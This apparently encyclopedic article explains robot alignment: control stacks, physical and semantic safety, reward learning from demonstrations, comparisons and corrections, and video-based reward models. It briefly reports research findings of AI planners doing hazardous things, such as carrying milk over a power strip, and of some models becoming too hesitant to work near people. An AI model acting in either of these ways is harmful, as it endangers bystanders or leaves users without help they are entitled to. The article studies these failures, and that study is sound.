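# Robot alignment methods: learned rewards, written principles and fail-safe mechanisms

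## What a robot is told to do, and where safety enters

Robot alignment is the branch of robotics and AI safety concerned with getting robots to act as people want, including in ways people never spell out. This was less of a concern with industrial robots, which repeated a fixed series of movements programmed by an engineer, behind a fence that kept other people away. Parada (2026) points out in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that most robots still run a narrow program or are remotely controlled by a human operator. Robots that run on general-purpose AI models take instructions in ordinary language and generate the movements themselves, in rooms that no engineer has inspected and where people are walking about.

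Suppose someone tells a household robot to take the soup to the table. The soup is close to boiling, the pot has no lid, and a two-year-old is sitting on the floor between the stove and the table. The person wants the robot to deliver the soup without hurting the child, but mentioned only the soup.

Developers can add safety at different points. The robot's *policy* is the program, usually a trained neural network, that turns what the robot senses into its next action. Developers can train the policy with a *reward*, a number that scores how well the robot behaved. They can also write a *constitution*, a list of principles in ordinary language, and give it to a model as instructions, train the model on it, or check the model's decisions against it. As a backup to these methods, *fail-safe mechanisms* bring the robot to a safe state when a part fails or the robot crosses a limit.

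A *safe state* is a condition the robot can stay in without causing harm. For an arm bolted to a workbench, standing still with the power off is usually safe. But a two-legged robot holding a pot of soup would fall over and spill it if its legs lost power.

### The control stack

Several programs control such a robot at once, arranged in levels with the slowest and most general at the top. The upper levels are easy to tell apart in Gemini Robotics 2, released on 30 July 2026, because Google DeepMind ships them as separate models.

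The top layer is Gemini Robotics ER 2, an *embodied reasoning model*, which means that it takes in images as well as text, plans the task and calls other programs to carry out the steps. Its model card (Google DeepMind, *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, 2026) lists text, images, video and audio as inputs and only text as output, so the model cannot turn a motor by itself. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes how developers register the programs below it as tools, and how the model works out the next step while the robot is still carrying out the current one.

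The main tool is a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a policy that turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction into motor commands. The card for the smaller VLA in the family, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), lists text, images and the robot's readings of its own joints as inputs. The output is numbers, not text. The full-size VLA can control the whole body of Apptronik's humanoid robot, Apollo 2. In Parada's example, the robot walks to a table, picks up a watering can, takes a few steps to a set of shelves and puts the can in a bin on the bottom shelf.

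*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's technical report on an earlier generation, describes in detail how the reasoning model hands work to the VLA. When a user wants a suitcase packed for London, the reasoning model looks up the weather forecast and issues an instruction about the rain jacket. The VLA divides this into actions of a few seconds each, such as taking the jacket from the wardrobe, and may split those into single motions of the gripper. The reasoning model then uses the cameras to judge whether the step has succeeded. Errors can occur at each of these stages. In the report's trials on eight long tasks, the total failure rate was 22%. Wrong plans accounted for 9 percentage points, movements that the VLA failed to complete for another 9, and steps that ended too early or too late for the remaining 4. With an ordinary general-purpose model as planner, the total was 44.5%,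 and most of the increase came from bad plans.

A *motion controller* below the VLA converts its commands into motor currents, keeps the robot balanced and limits how hard it pushes. It uses ordinary control engineering and does not process language. A *certified safety controller* is a separate computer or circuit that reads inputs such as an emergency-stop button or a laser scanner, and it can slow or halt the robot regardless of what the levels above have commanded. It carries out *safety functions*, which engineers have built and certified to a stated reliability. This controller is part of the particular robot and does not come with an AI model.

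| Level | What it puts out | Typical pace |
|---|---|---|
| Embodied reasoning model | Instructions in words, calls to tools | A new step every few seconds or slower; progress checks up to about 5 times a second |
| VLA | Movements, as numbers | About 250 ms from camera image to a batch of commands; 50 commands a second |
| Motion controller | Motor currents or torques | Several hundred to 1,000 updates a second |
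| Certified safety controller | Permission to move, or a slowdown or stop | Reaction within milliseconds to tens of milliseconds |

The lower two rows are common engineering values and vary from robot to robot. The VLA figures come from *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the report on the first generation, and newer models may well be faster. The delay arises because a model of that size is hard to run on board. The first Gemini Robotics therefore kept its large part in a data centre, which responded in under 160 ms, and a small decoder on the robot turned each response into a batch of commands. At 50 commands a second and a delay of 250 ms, the robot carries out twelve or thirteen commands before anything new in the picture can affect its movements. The 1.5 report tested success detection at five checks a second, the rate shown in the top row. Many models were too slow even for that, so their results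 were out of date by the time they arrived.

Not every robot has all these levels. Since autumn 2026, researchers have also let general-purpose models command robot arms directly, so that one slow model does the work of both upper levels. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with no training for the purpose, succeeded on average in 22.48% of attempts across 42 simulated tasks. That rate is low, but the best purpose-trained policy in the comparison reached only 19.34%.

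### Three kinds of safety

In *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, Google DeepMind divides its safeguards into semantic, physical and operational ones. This division is also useful for many robots besides its own.

*Physical safety* concerns collisions, force, speed and balance. According to *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, a paper from Google DeepMind and Princeton University, robot safety research focused mostly on physical safety until recently. These physical quantities are measurable, so the motion controller and the safety controller can enforce limits on them without interpreting what the robot is doing.

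*Semantic safety* is the avoidance of harm that depends on what things are and mean. The 1.5 report gives the examples of a box that may be too heavy to lift and a spilled liquid that someone may slip on. *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2*, a test set for such knowledge, adds the example of handing a child a hot cup of coffee. A program that plans collision-free paths treats a pot of soup and a pot of sand as the same object. A path that stays 40 cm from a toddler passes every collision check, but soup that sloshes out of the pot can still scald the child. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports errors of this type in current models: GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip, and Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into a bowl of water.

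*Operational safety* comes from the procedures and supervision around the robot, such as who may be in the room, when a person has to watch, and what the manufacturer rules out. For example, the model card for Gemini Robotics ER 2 includes an instruction to keep the model out of safety-critical work, meaning healthcare, transport and any other setting where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or damage to property. That would seem to include handling near-boiling soup around a toddler.

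A single action can involve more than one kind of safety. Parada writes that ER 2 can notice a person who comes too close and bring the robot to a safe stop. The hazard is physical, but the stop depends on a language model interpreting video correctly and then calling the right tool. Google DeepMind said the equivalent feature in version 1.5 was not a guaranteed safety-rated system. A certified safety controller may produce the same stop through a scanner and a circuit whose failure rate engineers have calculated, whereas the model-based stop has no such figure.

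### What changes when the model has a body

Much of the thinking about alignment developed around chatbots, which have an accidental safeguard because a person usually has to read the answer and act on it before anything happens. A robot lacks this safeguard because its output is a physical action, and some of the harm it can cause is irreversible. Zhu and colleagues tested six leading models as robot planners on 92 simulated tasks and 13 physical ones, all with some hazard built in, and found harm in between 9.06% and 76.92% of runs, depending on the model and the setting. These figures include potential harm, such as a knife passing over someone's hand, so they are not injury rates, but they do show how often a capable model will do something that a careful adult would not.

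A robot also has limited time to decide. If it is walking at 0.5 metres a second and the child jumps up and runs towards it at 1.5, the gap closes at 2 metres a second, so from two metres apart they would collide in one second. The gap shrinks by half a metre before a VLA with a 250 ms delay first responds, and by 10 cm before a safety controller with a 50 ms delay does. Zhu and colleagues tried using a general-purpose model, GPT-6 Luna, to check each proposed action, but each check took about 20 seconds. A task needed ten or more checks, which meant over three minutes of waiting, so they switched to faster models that return only a score.

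A robot has to infer its situation from cameras, and the inference is often wrong, whereas a chatbot receives its prompt exactly as the user typed it. Hansen and Xu tested how well ER 2 can identify the decisive moment in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee into a cup. Its accuracy was 91.3%, and it missed the true moment by an average of 0.96 seconds, which is long enough to overfill a cup. It correctly identified which fifth of a task the robot had reached 57.4% of the time. Hansen and Xu present both results as advances on the previous model, and they probably are, but a rule about children can only work if the robot recognizes that a child is there.

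A robot's body also has limits, which differ between machines. A chatbot can advise someone to lift a 30 kg box without any physical risk to itself, but a robot that tries to lift one may drop it or topple. Google DeepMind evaluated its On-Device 2 model mainly on standing two-armed robots, and the risks of mobile platforms and whole-body control are outside the model card's scope. Results from bench-mounted arms are therefore weak evidence of how a robot will perform when it walks while carrying something.

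A robot can do harm by failing to act, whereas a chatbot that declines to answer seldom leaves the user physically worse off. In one Google DeepMind demonstration, a model given a video of a child near an electric outlet identifies electric shock as the risk and puts the last possible moment to intervene at 3.5 seconds. A robot that did nothing in that situation would break no rule about its own movements. Excess caution can also cause milder problems. When Zhu and colleagues moved from simulation to a real arm, some models became so hesitant around people that they struggled to work alongside them, although they had managed similar scenes in simulation without trouble.

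Developers now test for several of these problems together. According to its *Evals* page, Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark checks whether a model in charge of a robot refuses tasks that break operating limits and triggers a protective stop when hardware fails or a person comes too near. It also checks whether the model avoids giving the VLA tasks it cannot do and asks a human when an instruction is ambiguous.

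### The soup, the child and three points of intervention

A reward shapes the robot's policy in training, long before the robot enters this kitchen. If the direct route past the child is 4 metres, the way round the table is 7, and the training reward gives 10 points for delivered soup and takes off 1 point per metre walked, the direct route scores 6 and the detour 3. Training then pushes the policy towards walking past the child. If the reward also takes off 5 points for carrying anything hot within a metre of a small child, the direct route drops to 1 and the detour wins. But the penalty only lowers the direct route's score and doesn't rule the route out. With a penalty of 2 points, the direct route would still win, 4 to 3. Even with a penalty of 5, it would win in a kitchen where the detour was longer than 9 metres, because the extra walking would lose more points than the penalty.

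A written principle takes effect later, during planning. If the constitution contains the line "keep hot liquids away from small children", the embodied reasoning model can consider it alongside the order and the camera image before the pot leaves the stove. It can then change the plan, for example by putting a lid on, taking a longer route or asking an adult to pick the child up. Nobody had to foresee this kitchen or set a number for it. However, the principle is vague, since "away from" gives no distance. The VLA also receives the principle only as a reworded instruction, perhaps to carry the pot round the far side of the table. Whether the robot's hands then hold the pot level depends on the policy and its training.

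The fail-safe covers the case where the child gets up and runs at the robot when it is halfway across, leaving no time to plan. When a scanner detects something inside a set distance, the safety controller commands a stop, overriding the VLA. This works even if the models above have mistaken the child for a cushion, because the controller doesn't have to identify the object. It also has no information about the soup. To stop within a tenth of a second from 0.5 metres a second, the robot has to brake at about half the acceleration of gravity, and a full pot will slop over, quite possibly onto the child. Stopping over half a second makes the braking five times gentler, but the robot travels 12.5 cm instead of 2.5 cm. The gentle stop is probably better when the robot is carrying soup and the hard stop when its hands are empty, but a safety controller that receives only a distance can't distinguish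 the two cases.

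## Learning a reward from demonstrations, comparisons and corrections

In the soup example, a developer had to make up the penalty for carrying something hot near a small child, and the robot's choice of route depended on whether that number was 2 or 5. For more than 25 years, researchers have tried to work out such numbers from what people do. A person can carry the soup while the robot records the route, choose between two routes, or push the robot's arm when it goes the wrong way.

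Suppose the robot has two routes to the table. Route A takes 10 seconds and passes 0.3 m from the child. Route B takes 14 seconds and passes at 1.0 m. The developers decide that the reward depends on time and distance, and that each second costs 0.1 points:

R = −0.1 × time + w × distance

Time and distance are *features*, which are measurable properties of a route. The *weight* w is the number of points each metre of distance from the child is worth. Route A scores −1 + 0.3w and route B scores −1.4 + w, so learning the reward means finding w.

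### Demonstrations

*Inverse reinforcement learning* searches for a reward that would explain the behaviour of someone who already acts well, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for the policy that earns the most of it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) showed that a reward fits only if, in every situation, the action the person took leads to at least as much expected future reward as any other available action. Each alternative action adds one inequality, and any reward that satisfies them all is a candidate.

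Usually, far too many rewards fit the demonstrations. If an adult carries the soup along route B, the inequality is −1.4 + w ≥ −1 + 0.3w, so w must be at least 0.57. Weights of 0.6 and 600 both fit. If the developers had not fixed the penalty for each second, a reward of zero for everything would also fit, because every route would then be equally good. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy, and the usual term now is *non-identifiability*. They proposed picking the reward under which the demonstrated behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. In the soup example the margin is 0.7w − 0.4, which grows with w, so their rule would return the largest weight the developers allow, even though nothing the adult did supports that choice.

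People are also inconsistent. If the same adult takes route A on another day, the only weight that makes both trips optimal is the one at which the two routes tie. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by assuming that people take better routes more often, though not always:

P(route) = exp(R(route)) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible routes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each extra point of reward makes a route about 2.7 times as probable. This distribution has the highest entropy of all those that reproduce the average features of the demonstrations, so it adds no preference between routes beyond what those averages require.

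To fit the weights, the algorithm compares the average features of the demonstrations with the averages the formula predicts. Suppose ten adults carry the soup and eight of them take route B. Their average distance from the child is 0.86 m. With w at 0, the formula gives route B a probability of 40% and predicts an average distance of only 0.58 m, so the algorithm raises w until the averages match, at about 2.55. If all ten adults had taken route B, w would have kept rising without limit.

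Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS units recorded over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. On 7,403 trips held back from training, the predicted route shared 78.79% of its distance with the route the driver took. Predicting the fastest route gave 72.38%, so the gain was modest. Roboticists still use the method. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) applied it to a real robot arm carrying a mug, with three demonstrations per task from each participant.

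Once the average features match, the robot earns as much reward as the demonstrators did, whatever their real weights were. This holds only if their reward was a weighted sum of the chosen features and the robot stays in the same surroundings. In a different kitchen, two rewards that fitted equally well may lead to different routes. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, characterized all the rewards that produce a given policy under a closely related model of choice. They showed that demonstrations of the same reward in sufficiently different environments can determine which one is right. With the soup, this might mean watching the same adult when there's no child in the room. If the adult still takes the long way round, the child was probably not the reason.

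### Comparisons

Demonstrating a movement can be hard, especially with an arm that has many joints. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, gave this as a reason to show people two movements and ask which they prefer. People also find it hard to put a number on a movement, and a comparison doesn't require one. The standard way to turn such answers into a reward is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which two statisticians published in 1952:

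P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(A) − R(B)))

If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. A one-point lead raises it to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. This is Ziebart's formula for a choice between two routes.

Suppose 80% of the people who compare the two soup routes prefer B. The formula gives 80% when R(B) − R(A) equals the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.39. That difference is 0.7w − 0.4, so w is 1.79 / 0.7, or about 2.55. One extra metre between the soup and the child is then worth 25.5 seconds of delay.

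That figure assumes that people chose route B because of the distance, but they may instead have disliked seeing hot soup move fast. If route A is 5 m long and route B 5.6 m, the robot moves at 0.5 metres per second on A and 0.4 on B. With speed in place of distance in the reward, a penalty of 17.9 points per metre per second also produces 80%. If the motors make 60 decibels on route A and 55 on route B, a noise penalty of 0.36 points per decibel in place of the speed penalty fits just as well.

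Asking a thousand more people to compare A with B would not help tell these rewards apart, because they all predict the same answers. Their predictions differ for other routes, such as C and D in the table. C follows A's path at the lower speed, and D follows B's path at the higher speed.

| Route | Speed | Time | Distance from child | Score if distance matters | Score if speed matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
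| A | 0.5 m/s | 10 s | 0.3 m | −0.23 | −9.93 |
| B | 0.4 m/s | 14 s | 1.0 m | 1.15 | −8.55 |
| C | 0.4 m/s | 12.5 s | 0.3 m | −0.48 | −8.40 |
| D | 0.5 m/s | 11.2 s | 1.0 m | 1.43 | −10.05 |

A robot with the distance reward would take route D. One with the speed reward would take route C and move slowly past the toddler, 0.3 m away. If people care about distance, 87% of them should prefer D to C, compared with 16% if they care about speed.

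*Active preference learning* lets the program choose which question to ask. Sadigh and colleagues generated pairs of movements for simulated cars and picked the pair whose answer would rule out the largest volume of possible weights. Their program found the right reward faster than methods that did not choose or construct their own questions. Many later systems maximize *information gain*, the expected reduction in the program's uncertainty from an answer. If the distance and speed rewards start out equally likely, asking about A and B gains 0 bits and asking about C and D gains 0.41, out of a maximum of 1 for a yes-or-no answer. One vote for D raises the probability of the distance reward from 50% to 84%, and a second raises it to 97%.

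Choosing questions by information gain also favours ones that people can answer, which was the aim of *Asking Easy Questions* (2019). If a person would be guessing whichever reward is right, the answer gives no information, so the program skips the question. The program can also ask people what they based their choices on. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) added questions about individual features to the comparisons in a laboratory study of driving style, and the learned reward came significantly closer to what participants wanted.

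All of these methods need someone to list the features beforehand. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the list with a neural network that computes a reward directly from what the agent observes and does. People compared short clips of the agent's behaviour, and training adjusted the network until its Bradley-Terry probabilities matched their answers. Meanwhile, the policy trained on the network's current reward and produced new clips to compare. People had to judge only about 0.1% of the agent's interactions, and could teach some new behaviours in about an hour. Teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip took 900 bits of feedback, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took roughly five hours of work. But such a network has no separate weight for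 the distance to the child. If it relies on speed or noise instead, developers can only find out by testing it on cases like C and D.

*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how large vision-language models can now supply the comparisons in place of people.

### Corrections

An adult who sees the robot heading past the child can also just push the arm away. Many robots that work near people give way to a push, but an ordinary controller treats it as a disturbance and goes back to the planned path as soon as the person lets go. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, treated the push as evidence that the reward was wrong. Their robot estimates the path the person was pushing it towards, compares its features with those of the planned path, and adjusts the weights:

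new weight = old weight + step size × (feature on corrected path − feature on planned path)

It then plans the rest of the movement with the new weights, so the correction takes effect during the same task.

Suppose the robot starts with w at 0.5. Route A scores −0.85 and route B −0.90, so it takes A. The adult pushes it away from the child, so that it will pass at 0.7 m instead of 0.3 m. With a step size of 1, w rises by 0.4 to 0.9. Route A now scores −0.73 and route B −0.50, so after one push the robot takes B from then on.

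The robot may also learn something from the same push that the adult did not intend. If the push makes the trip two seconds longer and the robot counts time in tens of seconds, the update also lowers the penalty for ten seconds from 1 point to 0.8. The robot now gives slightly less weight to speed, although the adult was only thinking of the child. In a 2018 follow-up, the same researchers therefore proposed that the robot learn from each push about one feature at a time.

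The timing of a correction may also carry information, but the update rule above treats an early push and a last-moment push alike if they change the path by the same amount. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) draws on 3,585 corrections by 120 people, with first pushes at all stages of the robot's movement. The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from them, but it followed a preset path. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) used the same deception with 60 people who supervised a robot arm putting shapes into holes. Such studies are good evidence of how people push a robot, but they can't show whether a robot that learned from the pushes would end up with the right reward.

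### Two robot studies from 2026

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested active comparisons with 25 people, who answered six questions per task. In one task, a robot carried a cup across a cluttered table and had to avoid passing over electronics. In the other, a delivery robot had to keep off asphalt roads. The program draws several sets of reward weights that are still plausible and computes a good route for each. It then asks the person to compare the two routes expected to reduce its uncertainty about the weights the most. If the original scene can't produce a useful question, the program rearranges the table or changes the road surfaces in simulation.

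Tung and colleagues measured success by correlating the learned reward's scores with those of the true reward, where 1 is a perfect match. The median correlation was 0.97 for the table task and 0.78 for the road task. A rival method, which picked its questions from random movements in random scenes, reached 0.75 and 0.57, although the difference on the table task was not statistically significant. Six answers can reveal a lot about these rewards because they have only four or five weights.

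Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, studied a situation closer to the soup. A simulated arm carried a mug of coffee past a laptop and a person. It had already learned from demonstrations, but the simulated demonstrator had ignored one feature, either the distance to the laptop or to the person. Twelve participants then answered ten questions for each case, under four conditions.

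The standard approach starts from everything the robot inferred from the demonstrations, including what it got wrong about the neglected feature. Merker and colleagues instead kept the weights that the robot had learned well, erased its belief about the neglected feature, and assumed that irrelevant objects such as an apple had weights near zero. Choosing questions by information gain then focuses them on the neglected feature. In some conditions the robot also told people which feature it was unsure about and asked them to focus on it. Both changes significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked best together. In simulations with artificial users, the corrected starting belief alone gave rewards 13.0% better than the standard method after five questions and 11.3% better after ten.

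They also ran the learned rewards on a real arm carrying a knife through a kitchen with a cat on the counter. When the demonstrations had neglected the cat, the version with the corrected starting belief kept the knife away from it, while the standard method still brought the knife much closer after ten questions.

In both studies, the researchers told participants what the robot was supposed to do and then measured whether it learned that goal from their answers. Neither study tested whether a robot would learn people's own wishes equally well, and those wishes may be vaguer or depend on features nobody listed.

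Participants in both studies also watched simulated movements. Merker and colleagues point out that running arbitrary movements on a real arm would be unsafe without a filter, and that with a filter people would see only acceptable behaviour. A reward model trained without examples of bad behaviour tends to score it too highly. Comparing movements is also physically easy for participants. They rated its physical demand at 3.8 on a scale from 0 to 100, while a separate group who guided a real arm by hand gave that task 31.7. The mental effort was about the same for both groups.

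### Do people choose the way the formula assumes?

Both Ziebart's formula and the Bradley-Terry model assume that people choose nearly rationally. They prefer the option with the higher reward, and they make fewer mistakes as the gap widens. Researchers call this *Boltzmann rationality* and often add a number β for how reliable the choices are:

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (R(B) − R(A))))

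People choose at random when β is 0 and never make a mistake when it is very high. The soup calculation took β to be 1. If it is really 2, the same 80% gives a w of 1.56, and if it is 0.5, w becomes 4.53. If instead one answer in five is a careless click, attentive people must have preferred B 87.5% of the time, which gives a w of 3.35. The choice of model alone can therefore change the estimated value of a metre by a factor of almost three.

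Some evidence suggests that people depart from the model in more systematic ways. In a small study for *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of a robot's behaviour, with the true score of each clip on the screen. In some kinds of comparison, most of them preferred the clip with the lower score, because the higher-scoring movement looked clumsy or indirect. Their choices alone can't show whether they made a mistake or cared about something the "true" score left out.

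Limited attention is a more serious problem for safety. Suppose the people comparing routes A and B watch the clock and don't notice the child. Most prefer A because it's four seconds faster, and B gets about 40% of the votes. If the program assumes they considered everything, it calculates a w of exactly 0, which gives distance from the child no value.

The formula also gives strange results when options are nearly identical. At a w of 2.55, route B is four times as probable as route A. If the robot adds a second version of A a few centimetres to one side, the probability of B falls from 80% to 67%, even though the extra route would not make a person care less about the child.

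Merker and colleagues account for attention by giving each feature its own β. If someone probably ignored distance, the program sets that β to 0 and learns nothing about distance from the answer, so it stays uncertain about distance and can ask again. When the robot asks people to focus on distance, the program sets the β of every other feature to 0. The answers then contain no information about how to weigh distance against other features. In simulations with one neglected feature, the learned reward improved quickly at first, then got worse as the questions continued. One participant was not "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature over the others.

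Another fix, which Bobu and colleagues proposed in 2018 for physical corrections, is for the robot to check whether any of its possible rewards explains what the person did. If an adult pushes the arm to save a glass, but the robot's reward covers only time and distance to the child, no choice of weights will explain the push well. The robot should then change its weights very little, whereas the simple update rule would change them as much as for any other push.

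A more ambitious approach is to learn people's typical mistakes from data along with their preferences. But behaviour alone can't separate the two, because reversing the signs of both β and every reward leaves the formula's probabilities unchanged. An adult who wants the soup kept away from the child and usually chooses well looks the same as one who wants it close and usually chooses badly. To rule out the second interpretation, researchers have to assume that people mostly choose well, or observe them on tasks where their preferences are already known.

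## Reward models that judge robot video

The rewards in the soup example apply only to carrying soup. To train the same robot to open a drawer, developers would have to choose new features and ask people new questions. Since about 2023, many developers have instead used vision-language models, which can in principle score any task that a camera can record. The model takes a video of the robot's attempt and the written instruction, and returns a score.

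Before reward models could judge robot video, engineers mostly wrote rewards by hand. A reward for opening a drawer might give 1 point for every centimetre the drawer has moved. A simulator stores that distance, so the program can look it up. On a real robot, someone has to fit a sensor to the drawer or write software that measures the distance from camera images, and then tune the reward by trial and error. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, blame such brittle rewards for much of the labour in real-world reinforcement learning. The usual alternative was to have a person score every attempt.

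Language models can now write reward programs too. But as Zhang and colleagues point out in their survey, these programs need the positions of objects as input, so they work best in simulators and in rooms full of sensors. A vision-language model needs only a camera. The simplest methods use an existing model without further training. TOPReward, for example, prompts a model to judge whether the video shows the task being completed and takes the probability of the answer "true" as the reward. But a score of 0.6 doesn't necessarily mean that the task is 60% done, so many recent systems train the model specifically to score robots.

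### Success, progress and comparison

Developers can train a model to judge from video whether a robot has finished its task, how much of the task is complete, or which of two attempts was better.

| Judgement | Input | Output | Correct answer in training | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final success | Instruction, one video | Probability that the task is done | Done or not done | −log of the probability given to the correct answer |
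| Progress | Instruction, one video up to the present moment | Share of the task complete, often in 5 or 10 levels | Often the share of a successful recording that has elapsed | −log of the probability given to the correct level |
| Comparison | Instruction, two videos | Probability that the first attempt is better | The better attempt | −log of the probability given to that attempt |

These losses are all versions of *cross-entropy*, which is largest for confident mistakes. If a model gives success a probability of 90% and the attempt did succeed, the loss is 0.11. If the attempt failed, the loss is 2.30, and training changes the model much more.

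A success score gives a robot little to learn from early in training. If the robot never opens a drawer, every attempt scores 0, even one in which it grasped the handle. A progress score would rate that attempt higher. However, many developers label progress by assuming it rises steadily with time, so the third of eight evenly spaced frames gets the label 3/8. If a robot spends the first six seconds of a ten-second recording lining up a key with a lock, the label reaches 60% before the key has gone in.

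Developers can't use elapsed time to label progress in failed attempts. It's hard to say whether a robot that dropped a cup on the way to the shelf was 30% or 50% done, but it clearly did worse than one that put the cup on the shelf. Comparisons let developers use failed recordings that they would otherwise throw away. But comparisons only rank recordings, and a policy needs a number to learn from, so developers have to train a progress score alongside the comparisons or fit one to them, for example with the Bradley-Terry model.

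### RoboReward

Lee and colleagues began by testing which kind of score helps a policy learn fastest. On three simulated tasks, they trained the same vision-language model to predict success, continuous progress or progress in five levels, and trained policies on each score. Both progress scores worked nearly as well as the simulator's true reward, while the learned success score did significantly worse. The researchers chose the five levels because people can label them more consistently than a continuous value.

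The model gives each recording one score from 1 to 5, based on the final state. A score of 1 means that nothing relevant to the task changed, 2 means a small but insufficient change, 3 means good progress with major requirements unmet, 4 means that a single minor requirement is missing, and 5 means a perfect result.

Most of the recordings come from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations on 22 types of robot. Lee and colleagues took at most 1,200 from each of its component datasets because many of these datasets repeat one task in one place. All of the demonstrations are successful, so a model trained only on them could score perfectly by always answering 5. The other source, RoboArena, contains real failures. People set tasks for competing policies and graded each result from 0 to 100.

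Lee and colleagues created more examples of failure without running a robot by pairing existing videos with new instructions. In one video, a robot puts a pepper into a pot on the stove. This counts as partial progress if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, because the robot moved the pepper, but it scores 1 if the instruction is to clean the pot. A vision-language model describes each video in detail, language models propose instructions that the video satisfies partly or not at all, and an automatic check removes examples whose score doesn't match the five-level scheme. They also cut successful videos short, for example just after the gripper has closed on the pepper, so that the recording shows an unfinished task.

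This produced 54,135 scored examples. Lee and colleagues used 45,072 of them to train two versions of the open model Qwen3-VL, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. People checked every example in the test set, RoboRewardBench, which has 2,831 recordings from 14 types of robot and shares no task descriptions with the training data. The benchmark measures the average distance between the level the model assigns and the correct one. If all five levels were equally common, a program that always answered 3 would have an average error of 1.2.

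Of the 22 models tested, RoboReward 8B had the smallest error, at 0.665. GPT-5 mini came second at 0.691, ahead of the larger GPT-5 at 0.811. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained for robotics, came 11th at 0.906, and a small Qwen2.5-VL model came last at 1.607. The general-purpose models date from 2025, and newer versions may well do better.

The models' errors vary widely between robots and scenes, which the averages don't show. GPT-5's error was 0.283 on one set of recordings and 1.366 on another. RoboReward 8B was the best model overall, but its error was 1.394 levels on a two-armed robot from the University of Tokyo. Much of RoboReward's accuracy comes from training on the manufactured failures. When Lee and colleagues trained the 4B version without them, its error rose from 0.845 to 1.450. Its error on RoboArena recordings hardly changed, so training on real failures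 from one type of robot had not enabled it to recognize failures on others.

RoboReward 8B was then tested as a reward on a real WidowX arm, in two settings that the policy had not seen. The tasks were to put a toy monkey on a towel and to open a drawer. At the end of each attempt, the policy received a reward from a person, RoboReward 8B or Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

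| Source of the reward | Toy monkey | Drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The gap between RoboReward and the person on the monkey task, 10 successes against 15, could be due to chance because there were so few trials. RoboReward's lead over Gemini on the same task, 10 against 2, is much less likely to be due to chance.

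### Robometer and Robo-Dopamine

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained one model to judge progress, judge success and compare pairs of videos, using the sum of the three losses. Their dataset has over a million recordings from 21 types of robot, including many failures without progress labels. They built the comparisons automatically. Some pairs contain a success and a failure at the same task, and others contain a video of the right task and a video of a different one. For the rest, they played part of a successful video backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work. Both videos in a pair always have eight frames, so the model can't use length as a clue to quality.

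Liang and colleagues tested whether the model's scores correctly ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task. They used 976 new recordings from three institutions and measured the ranking with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect order and about 0 for a random one. A version trained only on progress reached 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding the failed recordings raised it to 0.64. If there are no ties, the three versions ordered about 66%, 77% and 82% of pairs correctly. RoboReward 4B reached 0.50 on the same recordings.

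*Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares two moments within one attempt. Its model takes images from several cameras of the start, the goal, and the scene before and after a movement. It outputs a *hop*, which measures progress as a share of what was left to do, or a setback as a share of what had been achieved. Going from 60% to 80% complete covers half of the remaining 40%, so the hop is 0.5. Slipping from 60% to 30% loses half of what had been achieved, so the hop is −0.5. Hops can never take the running total past 100%, whereas small errors could if the model predicted plain differences. To limit the remaining drift, Tan and colleagues average the running total with two other estimates, one measured directly from the start and one from the goal.

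The extra cameras help because the gripper often hides the object it is holding. On 180 recordings of stacking blocks, folding a T-shirt and clearing a desk, the model classified the outcome correctly 92.8% of the time with several cameras and 83.9% with one. GPT-5 also scored 83.9%. Tan and colleagues found that such general-purpose models often classified near-misses as successes.

### How a score changes a policy

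Liang and colleagues started with π0, a VLA from Physical Intelligence. The model succeeded in 20% of attempts at their first task. Robometer scored each frame of the robot's attempts and determined when the task was done. A learning algorithm called DSRL then made movements with higher scores more likely. DSRL leaves π0 unchanged and trains a small network to choose the random noise from which π0 generates its movements. A person only had to put the objects back between attempts. Within 45 minutes, the success rate rose to 85%. On a task with two stages, it rose from 20% to 70%.

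With RoboReward as the scorer, success on the first task reached only 55%, and success on the two-stage task stayed at 20%. RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the robot had picked up the wrong object. These scores ended the attempts early and trained the policy to repeat the mistake.

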